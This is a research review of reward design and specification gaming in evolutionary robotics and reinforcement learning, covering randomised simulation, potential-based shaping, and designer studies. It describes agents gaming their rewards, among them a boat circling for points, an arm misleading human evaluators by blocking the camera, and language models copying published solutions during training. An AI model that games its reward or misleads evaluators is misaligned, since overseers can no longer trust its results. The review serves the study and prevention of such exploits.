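Jakobi tried the method on a Khepera that had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. His simulation replaced the T-junction with two straight corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first, the software turned it ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of the second. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi kept this error but varied the readings of the sensors facing that stretch of wall so that the robot could not rely on it. The sensors gave their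 maximum reading in some trials, a low reading in others, and random values in the rest. He also varied the corridor's width from 13 to 23 cm, along with its length, the robot's starting angle, and the length and side of the lit section. For the base set, he added small random offsets to the wheel speeds and changed the sensors' response between trials.

The simulation took about 300 lines of code, and a typical run took about four hours on one workstation. Jakobi estimated that the same run would take more than 17 months on a real robot. He downloaded one evolved controller onto a Khepera robot, which turned the correct way in all 60 trials across corridors of three widths. In a second experiment, the gantry robot had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square under flickering lamps. It succeeded in 195 of 200 trials.

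The 17-month figure overstates the time the simulation saved, because nobody would have run so many trials on a real robot. The triangle task allows a fairer comparison. An earlier team took about 36 hours to evolve controllers for it on the gantry itself, while Jakobi's took about 12 hours of computing. The earlier controllers were about 80% reliable in favourable lighting and failed completely under the flickering lamps. Neither lines of code nor computing hours measure design time, which was Mataric and Cliff's concern.

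Randomisation reduces the work of patching because one measure blocks many exploits, including ones the designer hasn't thought of. Jakobi didn't have to list the ways a controller might use the false wall. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune arrived at the same remedy after an exploit, in an experiment described in Lehman and colleagues' collection. They wanted neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but they had presented the two in strict alternation. Networks evolved that ignored the objects and reversed whatever had happened last time. Randomising the order solved the problem.

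Random variation doesn't repair a bad score, however. Krcah's pole creatures obeyed the simulated physics, and varying the friction or the ground wouldn't have made the fitness function distinguish a fall from a jump. Ofria's first patch was itself a form of randomisation, and it failed because a program could benefit even if it got past the test only some of the time. The size of the exploit's score matters too. Suppose an exploit scores $H$ in a fraction $q$ of trials and nothing in the rest, while a controller that behaves as intended always scores $h$. The exploit has the higher average whenever $q > h/H$. If it scores ten times as much as the intended behaviour, it must fail in more than nine trials out of ten before selection favours the intended behaviour. Jakobi's method therefore suits scores with a low maximum, and he assumed from the start that the fitness function was correct.

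The method also takes a good deal of judgement. Jakobi thought the hardest part was identifying the implementation aspects, because many are by-products of modelling that are easy to miss. A designer may know that a sensor returns values between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. That range belongs to the base set, but any particular pattern of values within it is an implementation aspect, and if the simulation always returns 7, evolution can exploit that. Too much variation, however, may prevent any reliable controller from evolving. Jakobi first tried the triangle task with the earlier team's type of network and evolutionary algorithm, but run after run failed, so he had to replace both. The method had moved some of the work from patching exploits to getting the system to learn.

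He claimed success only for certain kinds of robot and behaviour, and noted that nobody had yet tried the approach on robots with complex movement, such as insect-like walkers. A later survey of the field includes a 1998 study by Jakobi in which an eight-legged robot's controller evolved in simulation and was then transferred to the real robot.

### Task knowledge in the score

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys mainly work that involved real robots. It sorts fitness functions into seven classes according to how much the designer had to know about the solution beforehand. Functions based on training data require the most knowledge, because the designer must already have examples of correct behaviour. Behavioural functions come next and reward particular ways of acting, such as driving straight. Aggregate functions require the least knowledge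 and measure only the result, such as the distance a robot walked. Tailored functions combine behavioural and aggregate terms and fall between those two classes.

Behavioural and tailored functions make up 34 of the 53 entries in the survey's tables. Nelson and colleagues describe both types as "formulated by trial and error based on the human designer's expertise", which is about as close as this literature comes to confirming that designers routinely revised their scores. A function that Floreano and Mondada used for navigating without collisions shows how much a designer could write into one line:

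$$f = \text{mean}(v_l, v_r)\,\left(1-\sqrt{|v_l-v_r|}\right)\,(1-s_{ir})$$

Here $v_l$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the left and right wheels, and $s_{ir}$ is the strongest reading from the infrared sensors, which rises as the robot nears an obstacle. If every quantity runs from 0 to 1, a robot driving straight at full speed in open space scores 1. A robot that circles with one wheel at full speed and the other at half speed scores about 0.22. A robot that drives straight at full speed beside a wall, with a sensor reading of 0.8, scores 0.2. The first factor alone would give the circling robot 0.75 and the robot beside the wall 1.

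The second and third factors could have been patches, but Floreano and Mondada could also have written all three at the start, and the finished formula would look the same. In some other functions the purpose of a term is easier to guess. Capi and Doya rewarded a robot for visiting three places in order, and took away 30 points if it only spun on the spot. Macinnes and Di Paolo let their robots settle before measuring how far they moved, so as not to select robots that merely fell over. That was in 2004, ten years after Sims's creatures, so they may have avoided the exploit because they already knew about it.

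Some of this task knowledge was there to shape rewards rather than block exploits, for tasks so hard that every controller in the first generation might fail. Other terms may have been unnecessary. Ten entries in the tables used aggregate functions, including one in which a six-legged robot, scored only on the distance it walked on a treadmill, evolved a working gait after 23 generations. Nelson and colleagues concluded that many of the arguments for more complex functions were not completely sound, at least for simple tasks. The number of terms in a fitness function is therefore a poor measure of the effort spent blocking exploits.

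Nelson and colleagues also point out that the survey covers mostly successes, because researchers probably didn't publish most attempts that failed to produce a working controller. A project abandoned after its second exploit, like Punch's search for carbon structures, would leave no fitness function to classify.

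## Case reports from games and simulated robots

In most evolutionary experiments, a candidate gets one score for its whole trial. A reinforcement learning system can earn a reward at every step, which helps it learn long tasks but also lets it collect the same small reward repeatedly, as in an early experiment with a simulated bicycle.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to keep a bicycle upright and then to ride it to a goal a kilometre away. A program steering at random would hardly ever get that far, so they shaped the reward by rewarding the program for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments, they did not penalize it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the result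 that the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

A hypothetical example shows why circling earned reward. Suppose the program earned one point for each metre of progress towards a goal 1,000 metres away and lost none for moving away from it. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle approaches the goal for half of each lap, so each lap earns about 60 points. After 17 laps the program has earned more than the 1,000 points it would get for riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling.

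A designer who saw the bicycle circling to collect reward for progress might penalise turning. That patch would be too strict, since a bicycle that starts out facing the wrong way has to turn. A better patch is to penalise retreat at the same rate as progress is rewarded, because each lap then gives no net reward.

Cook's *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* reports that an earlier reinforcement learning approach used 1,700 practice rides and still couldn't ride in a straight line. This is the only count attached to early bicycle experiments, and it covers the program's attempts. The number of reward functions its designers tried would be a better measure of their labour.

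About twenty years after Randløv and Alstrøm, Le and Chung used newer algorithms to train a single agent to steer a simulated bicycle to its target without shaping. Stronger algorithms can find exploits sooner, but here they also removed the need for shaping rewards, which had caused an exploit in the earlier work.

### Why reward around a loop can cancel

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed which shaping rewards can be added without changing the optimal policy. They traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that did not meet this condition. In one case, David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, and it learned to vibrate against the ball to touch it as often as possible.

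In the safe form, the designer gives every state $s$ a **potential** $\Phi(s)$, a number that says how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$ is

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. The system trains on the original reward $R$ plus $F$. A move to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much.

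Klassen's slides illustrate this with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the fourth, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Each move between positions earns −1, and the final move to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right between positions. The alternative is to give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9.

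| Behaviour | Original reward | With a bonus for moving right | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move right | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One move right, then back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| From the first position straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the simple bonus, moving back and forth earns 1 point per round trip. After 107 round trips, the system has earned more than it would by going to the goal. The potential-based version gives the same bonus for moving right but subtracts it when the system moves left, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

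The same thing happens on any route. Over $T$ steps, from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in between is added once and subtracted once, multiplied by the same power of $\gamma$ both times, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the route is a loop and $\gamma$ is 1, those states are the same and the sum is zero. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the run never ends, the last state's term shrinks to zero and the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the system does.

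The $\gamma$ inside the formula is easy to leave out. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the system moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back. The first move gives a reward of $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$. The second gives $-3$, which is $-2.7$ after discounting, so the two cancel. If the designer used the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ instead, the first move would give 3 and the second would still give $-2.7$ after discounting, so the system would gain 0.3 from the loop.

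Potential-based shaping changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. Because the old and new reward functions rank every policy identically, potential-based shaping passes the strict test that Skalse and colleagues derived for all stochastic policies. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any added reward that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

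Without discounting, Klassen's version of the guarantee assumes that every rollout eventually reaches the same final state, so that $\Phi(s_T)$ is the same for all of them. If the designers stop rollouts after a fixed number of steps, a rollout that stops in a promising state keeps some of its shaping reward even if it never finishes the task.

Designers still have to choose the potential. The ideal potential for each state is the total reward that the best policy would earn from there, but finding that value requires solving the task. Ng and colleagues tested rough estimates. In a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went the intended way at least 80% of the time, they estimated progress at about 0.8 squares per step. A square 8 steps from the goal therefore got a potential of $-8/0.8$, or −10. A poor estimate can slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best.

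### The boat that never finished the race

The theorem protects the original reward $R$, including any mistakes in it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described such a mistake in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had included it in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race.

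The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

The agent trained on the game's score, so the targets were its whole reward. DeepMind later described them as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, which is a good description if the real reward is for finishing quickly and the targets are hints along the way. Adding potential-based shaping to the score would have left circling in the lagoon a better policy than finishing the race. A designer first had to write a reward for finishing, and could then replace the targets with a potential that rises along the course, so that circling earned nothing.

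Clark and Amodei suggested several ways to avoid writing a reward function by hand. The agent could imitate human players, most of whom try to finish. People could judge its behaviour during training, and a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. The agent could also infer a sensible reward from many similar games, although the inference might be wrong. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues found that an agent had exploited human feedback by moving a simulated robot arm between the camera and its target, so that the arm only appeared to be in the right place.

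OpenAI used the game's own score as the reward, which took almost no design work. The blog post describes an exploit and ideas for research but no patch, so it documents the failure well but doesn't show how many rounds a repair would take.

### Rewards for stacking bricks

Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind published their reward terms in more detail in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017). They trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm and gripper had nine joints, and each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the arm never learned the full task, because random movements almost never stacked the bricks.

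The team therefore built a composite reward from several terms.

| Term | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Fingers positioned around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | Bricks stacked | 1 |
| Smooth reach | Rises as the fingers approach the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Smooth approach to stacking | While grasped, rises as the brick nears its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |

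With only the grasp term added, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding the reach term sped this up, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. It learned the full task only when the team also added the smooth terms, and then it needed fewer than 10 million steps, equivalent to less than 10 hours on 16 real robots.

Popov and colleagues reported three unexpected failures. In one, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick instead of grasping it, because the team had calculated the reward from the wrong point on the brick. The published grasp condition measures the brick's height, since they believed the brick could be raised only if the arm was holding it.

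The third failure was harder to classify. The arm held the brick without stacking it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. Suppose the arm picks up the brick at step 30. Holding it for the remaining 120 steps earns $120 \times 0.25 = 30$ points. Stacking the bricks by step 50 earns about 100 points over the remaining steps, so the reward function does give more reward for stacking than for holding. But early in training, the arm usually fails to stack. If a failed attempt earns nothing for the rest of the episode, trying to stack earns more on average than holding only if it succeeds more than one time in four. Training can get stuck long before the arm becomes that reliable.

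If holding the brick instead had a potential of 0.25, the arm would gain about 0.25 points once, when it picked the brick up, and lose them when it let go. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would lose $0.25 - 0.99 \times 0.25 = 0.0025$ points for each further step of holding. The arm would also have little incentive to flip the brick, because it would lose the reward when the brick fell. It could still grasp the brick awkwardly, since the potential would be the same for a good grasp and a bad one.

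Most robotics teams don't use this approach. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler, direct shaping rewards, which lack that guarantee. Earlier studies had reported faster learning with potentials, but mostly in grid worlds and other small systems. Engineers may also find it hard to express what they know as a potential. For example, useful advice such as "keep the grip loose enough to let go later" doesn't readily translate into a number for each state.

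Popov and colleagues also reduced the need for shaping by starting some attempts partway through the task, at points along the path of a controller that could already stack. With these starting points, the original reward of 1 or 0 was enough for every agent to learn the task within a million steps. But someone first has to train such a controller or demonstrate the movements, so the method replaces some reward design with other work.

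The final comparison took at least 80 training runs. The team tested four reward functions, each with two sets of starting positions, and trained ten agents under every condition. The count excludes any runs used to choose learning rates. It also excludes any reward functions that failed earlier, which the paper does not tally.

### Flaws in a simulated game of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019) used almost no reward design. They wanted to see what behavior competition alone would produce, partly because writing reward functions or collecting demonstrations can be "time consuming and costly". They trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers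 earned the opposite. Both teams earned zero during the first 40% of each game, while the hiders prepared.

The reward had one other term, a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. According to Packt Hub's summary of the project's surprises, without a penalty, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. A hider that ran away was still hidden, so the score was accurate. The penalty changed the game to exclude a strategy that the researchers didn't want.

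The other exploits came from the simulated physics. Hiders used a flaw in how the simulator handled contact between objects to push ramps out of the play area. Seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. They also learned to climb from a ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along while off the ground, and any box they gripped moved with them.

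Potential-based shaping can't prevent any of these, because there was no shaping reward to correct. An engineer would have to change the physics. That can take a long time, as Taylor and Massey found in 2001 when they tried to recreate Karl Sims's evolved creatures. The creatures kept breaking the physics engine, so the researchers had to add a large range of checks.

Box surfing shows how long an exploit can go undiscovered. The hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million games. The seekers learned to use ramps after another 75 million, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away about 10 million games later. Baker and colleagues thought that locking the ramps would be the last strategy. Box surfing appeared after 380 million games, about 270 million games after the previous qualitatively new strategy.

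With the default model, reaching the ramp defence took 132 million games and 34 hours. At the same rate, the 380 million games before surfing first appeared would take about 98 hours. Changing the simulator so that agents could push themselves along only on the ground might take an afternoon. If a team then retrained from scratch to check the result, it would need about four days to reach the point at which surfing had first appeared, and longer to look for whatever came next.

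The researchers welcomed this surprise because they were studying how strategies develop, and they reported surfing as the fifth of six stages. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built a shelter. They learned this defence during training without human labour, but teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. A team training a controller for real robots could not have treated the flaw as a finding, since no real robot can surf a box this way.

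### How much effort the accounts imply

Popov and colleagues came closest to describing the labour involved. They wrote that a suitable shaping reward for a complex task "may require considerable effort and experimentation", and that a small mistake can make learning fail completely. Both remarks apply to all shaping work, including the many hours a team may spend before the arm picks up anything. Of the three failures they reported, only the flipped brick was clearly an exploit.

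Writing about hide-and-seek, OpenAI's researchers said that building environments "is not easy" and that agents quite often find a way to exploit them. Laughing Squid's *Virtual Artificial Intelligent Agents Use Previously Unknown Strategies* reprinted the passage. It supports the view that exploits are a routine part of the work, but it gives only a rough idea of their frequency and does not include the time needed to fix them.

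The contributions list in Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek paper credits four of the seven authors with work on the environment or its variants. The same four also built models and infrastructure, obtained early results, ran comparisons or produced the final video. The list doesn't separate building the environment from repairing it, and most of the building would have been necessary even if the agents had never found an exploit.

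Together, these accounts support the claim that designing rewards and environments took much of the time in some projects, but not that blocking exploits took up most of it. Popov and colleagues also had to modify their learning algorithm and spread training over 16 parallel workers before the arm could learn the full task efficiently. That work counts toward the total engineering time too, and the paper gives no hours for either kind of work.

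## Surveys, interviews and observed design sessions

Reports on single projects usually leave out the hours spent and the failed attempts. Some researchers have therefore asked reward designers how they work, or watched them do it. Booth, Knox and colleagues did both in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023).

### What 24 practitioners reported

One survey covered 24 people who had designed a reward function in the past year, at the AI research divisions of two large companies and at two US research universities. Of these, 22 (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. Repeated revision therefore seems to be normal practice, but people revise reward functions for several reasons. Respondents also reported whether they had seen unsatisfactory behaviour after training and what they had changed in response. They could choose more than one answer.

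| What respondents saw and did | Number out of 24 |
|---|---|
| The agent used a loophole, so they changed the reward function | 7 |
| Performance stalled, so they changed the reward function | 13 |
| Performance stalled, so they changed the algorithm or its settings | 11 |
| They saw no unsatisfactory behaviour | 4 |

Nearly twice as many people had changed the reward function to get past a stall as had changed it to close a loophole. This is evidence against the claim that exploits account for most of the work, at least in this kind of project. The evidence is weak because it counts people, not hours, and one loophole could take longer to fix than several stalls. With only 24 people, the true share who had closed a loophole could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%, even if they had been chosen at random. They were volunteers, mostly working on robots, gridworlds and games, and none reported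 training a language model.

Most respondents judged a reward function by training an agent on it. Eighteen watched the agent after training, and twelve during training. Only two scored example rollouts, a check that can reveal some mistakes without training an agent.

### One-hour sessions with a toy task

For the observed sessions, the team recruited 30 people from four US research universities and gave each an hour to train an agent in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of a grid and water in another, and walls block some moves. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. The agent becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Its score is the number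 of steps on which it isn't hungry.

Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They could watch the trained agent, see where it spent its time and try again. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best attempt.

Participants tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions, and all but two tried more than one. At least once, half of them made a change after mentioning an error they had noticed. The average is a poor guide to how many rounds a project needs, because the session's length limited the number of attempts. Training one agent with a neural network took 3 to 11 minutes, so someone who let every run finish could not have made many more attempts.

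The researchers then checked, for every placement of food and water, whether each submitted reward function **encoded the task**, meaning that the best policy under it would do as well on the task as the best policy under the true score. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were close together, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible, a failure rate of 53%. The first 12 participants had a 6 × 6 grid, and only 4 succeeded. After seeing them struggle, the team switched to a 4 × 4 grid, and 10 of the remaining 18 succeeded.

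The task was difficult partly because the software moved the food and water each time a participant trained a new agent. If every placement was equally likely, someone who trained four agents had about a one in five chance of never seeing the food and water in opposite corners. That person could see all four agents succeed and still submit a faulty reward function. A real project has more time to test, but it usually has far more possible layouts than the 12 in this task.

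Nearly all the participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone. A participant who entered 1 for the two states without hunger and 0 for the others would have encoded the task on the first attempt, so participants could have avoided some of the work of revising their reward functions. Designers may not have such an easy option in harder tasks, such as stacking Lego bricks.

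### Why one agent would stay at the water

Participant P25 described a common way of choosing the four rewards, which was to give the best state the highest reward, the worst state the lowest, and the other two something in between. P25 also thought that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger.

| State | True score | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
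| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

Each number looks reasonable by itself, but the agent maximises their sum over time. An agent that stays at the water and drinks at every step is hungry but never thirsty. It earns about 0.3 per step, or 60 points over 200 steps, even though its true score is 0.

Suppose the food is 9 steps away, the greatest distance in the 4 × 4 grid, and the agent is lucky enough to arrive without becoming thirsty. It eats until it gets thirsty, which takes 10 steps on average, and then has to walk back.

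| Stage | Steps | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 | 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walk back thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1) = −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 2.65 |
| Stay at the water instead | 29 | 29 × 0.3 = 8.7 |

Even this lucky trip earns less than a third as much as staying put, and its chance is $0.9^9$, or about 39%. On the other trips the agent gets thirsty before it can eat and has to turn back. With those failures included, the average trip earns about −1.4 points. With the food only 3 steps away, the same calculation gives about 0.32 points per step for seeking food and 0.30 for staying, so the same four numbers can work in one layout and fail in another.

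The obvious patch, lowering the reward for sitting at the water from 0.3 to 0, fails at a distance of 9 steps. Staying would earn 0, but the lucky trip would earn about −0.35, because the nine penalties on the way back outweigh the food, so the agent would stay. The designer would also have to remove the penalty for being hungry and thirsty, or penalise hunger equally with and without thirst.

Among the 30 participants, 83% ranked states by how good they were, as P25 did, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up. P23 remarked that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty would collect points at the water instead of looking for food, but the reward function P23 submitted still gave 0.5 for that state. It failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

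These rates may not apply to professional engineers. All the participants were students except one postdoctoral researcher. Seven were undergraduates, and passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to count as an expert. Experienced engineers might make fewer mistakes, especially with more than an hour to work, but they rarely get a task this simple, with four numbers to choose and an exact definition of success. The sessions show that people with training in the subject can create an exploit in a very small reward function without noticing it, but not how long it would take to fix.

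### When the reward function suits only one algorithm

A reward function can also need redesigning when nobody has found a loophole. Booth and colleagues call a reward function **overfitted** if it works well with the algorithm and settings used to tune it but worse than some alternative across a wider range. Let $M(r,D)$ be the average true score of agents trained with reward function $r$ under a set of conditions $D$. If the designer tuned the reward under conditions $D_1$, a part of $D$, then $r_1$ is overfitted when some other reward function $r_2$ satisfies

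$$M(r_1,D_1) > M(r_2,D_1) \quad \text{and} \quad M(r_1,D) < M(r_2,D)$$

To see how much the choice of conditions matters, the team ranked 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty by the true scores of agents trained on them with Q-learning, a simple algorithm. They repeated the ranking with different discount factors and learning rates (how far each update moves the agent's estimates). They also ranked 107 reward functions from the human sessions under Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks, PPO, A2C and DDQN.

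They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau_b$, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Conditions compared | Reward functions | $\tau_b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
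| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

If we ignore ties, a $\tau_b$ of 0.07 means that two rankings put about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. Even the highest value, 0.25, corresponds to about 62 or 63. The true rankings may agree somewhat better, because chance differences between training runs lower these correlations and each reward function had only ten runs under each set of conditions. But chance doesn't explain the largest gaps. When the team retrained agents 1,000 times with one reward function, their average total score was somewhere between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, but between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

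A team that changes its algorithm may have to design its reward function again. Suppose a team tries four reward functions for its first algorithm, then changes algorithm twice and has to try four more each time. It goes through twelve rounds of design, and none of the extra eight is a response to an exploit. Borrowing a reward function carries a similar risk, because it may have been written for a different algorithm. Fifteen of the 24 survey respondents had started from somebody else's reward function.

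The true score partly avoided this problem. It was the best of the 107 reward functions under PPO and A2C, but not under DDQN. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the chosen algorithm learn. A later change of algorithm would then affect only the second definition.

Of the 22 participants in the human sessions who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. The test was rather easy to fail. A reward function counted as overfitted if any of the participant's other attempts beat it by 20,000 points over 5,000 training rounds, which is only four extra steps without hunger per 200-step round, under any one of three standard algorithms. When the researchers instead averaged performance over all three algorithms, they counted 11 of 24 (46%) as overfitted.

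### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Driving has no exact score like Hungry Thirsty's, so a designer has to weigh progress against comfort and the risk of a crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and wrote to some of the researchers to ask how they had designed their rewards. Researchers on eight of the papers described their process, and all of them had tuned the reward by trial and error until the agent's driving satisfied them. Booth and colleagues cite this as a finding about all 19 papers, but the other 11 provide no evidence either way.

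The finished reward functions still had serious flaws. For nine of them, Knox and colleagues could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. For example, if a reward function gives 1 point per metre and deducts 100 for a collision, a car that crashes halfway along a 1,000-metre route scores 400 points, while a parked car scores 0.

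The team also calculated the crash rate above which each reward function would score staying parked higher than driving. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as the team's rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, although one was designed for a racing game and shouldn't be judged by this comparison.

A designer might choose such a small penalty because an agent that is still learning crashes often, and a large penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. A team that stops tuning as soon as the car drives acceptably may leave the penalty too small.

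Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in these papers, and suggested that trial and error had probably caught them before publication. If so, the designers did some patching that their papers don't mention. The comparison with a parked car takes a few minutes of arithmetic and, unlike trial and error, no training run. Checks like this won't find every exploit, but they could make some rounds of patching unnecessary.

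### Measuring designers' time and effort

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, timed people as they designed rewards. They wanted to reduce the rework needed when a change that corrects a robot's behaviour in one environment spoils it in another. Designers usually look for one reward function that works in all the training environments. In the divide-and-conquer method, they write a separate reward function for each environment, and a statistical procedure infers a common one from these.

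The study tested both methods on 30 people in a gridworld and 60 people with a simulated robot arm, all recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants used sliders to adjust the reward function's weights until the robot followed a path shown on the screen. Designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average. It also produced better behaviour in new environments, with 69.8% less regret (the shortfall from the best possible true reward).

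In further gridworld tests, the separate method was clearly faster with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. A single reward function that works in three environments is still fairly easy to find, while the separate method requires the designer to write nine functions for nine environments. People using the usual method tended to finish sooner when more reward functions would have worked in every environment, although that result was not statistically significant.

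These times exclude much of what a real project involves. Participants didn't have to decide what good behaviour looked like, because the screen showed them. They also didn't have to wait for training, since a planning program worked out the robot's path from the weights. The experiment compares two ways of setting weights and doesn't separate time spent on exploits from the rest.

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. When the practitioners were given a score for how well a reward function agreed with an expert's preferences between rollouts, they picked one that produced good behaviour 41% more often and reported less mental effort.

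Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. All of them could see how many points their weights gave each rollout in a set of video clips, and six also saw the agreement score. Those six changed their weights 44 times on average, and the other five 50 times. Agents trained on the final weights reached the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% in the group without it. Four of the five people without the score had agents that never reached the pad.

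Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant made 5 changes and got a perfect success rate, while another made 79 and got 0%. The number of revisions is therefore a poor measure of useful work. It also depends heavily on how long each attempt takes. Participants here made dozens of changes because the feedback was immediate, while the Hungry Thirsty participants had to train an agent each time and tried about four reward functions in an hour.

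We found no study that records how many hours reward designers spend on each activity, and no later survey like the one by Booth and colleagues.

### Interviews with people who build training environments

None of these studies covers the environments that AI companies now use to train language models. The best qualitative evidence on those comes from interviews that Barber and Denain published by early 2026 through Epoch AI, a research organisation. They asked 18 people, nine by phone or video and nine in writing, what environments look like, how laboratories use them, what makes a good one and where the field is going.

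Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. One researcher mentioned models that search for a published solution or read a project's later code changes, and called protection against such cheating "the minimum". The startup founder who spoke of "many many iterations" of checking did not say how many there were or how long each took.

Several interviewees named quality control at scale as an obstacle. One founder called it the "number one bottleneck". This founder said it was not that hard to find experts to write tasks, but it was hard to manage them and check their work. A researcher at one of the newer AI developers worried about keeping contractors motivated, stopping them from just having a language model write the tasks, and confirming that someone had really verified the results. Another founder said the company would be earning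 more if it weren't so hard to produce enough good tasks.

This is an alternative to the claim that exploits take up most of the effort, although the two overlap. Quality control includes looking for exploits, but also finding broken websites, unclear instructions and impossible tasks. A company could spend most of its checking time on those other problems and still regard reward hacking as the most serious fault. Also, a bottleneck is whatever limits output, which may not be the activity that takes the most hours. If a startup has 40 people writing tasks and 5 overworked reviewers, review is the bottleneck, even though writing takes most of the labour.

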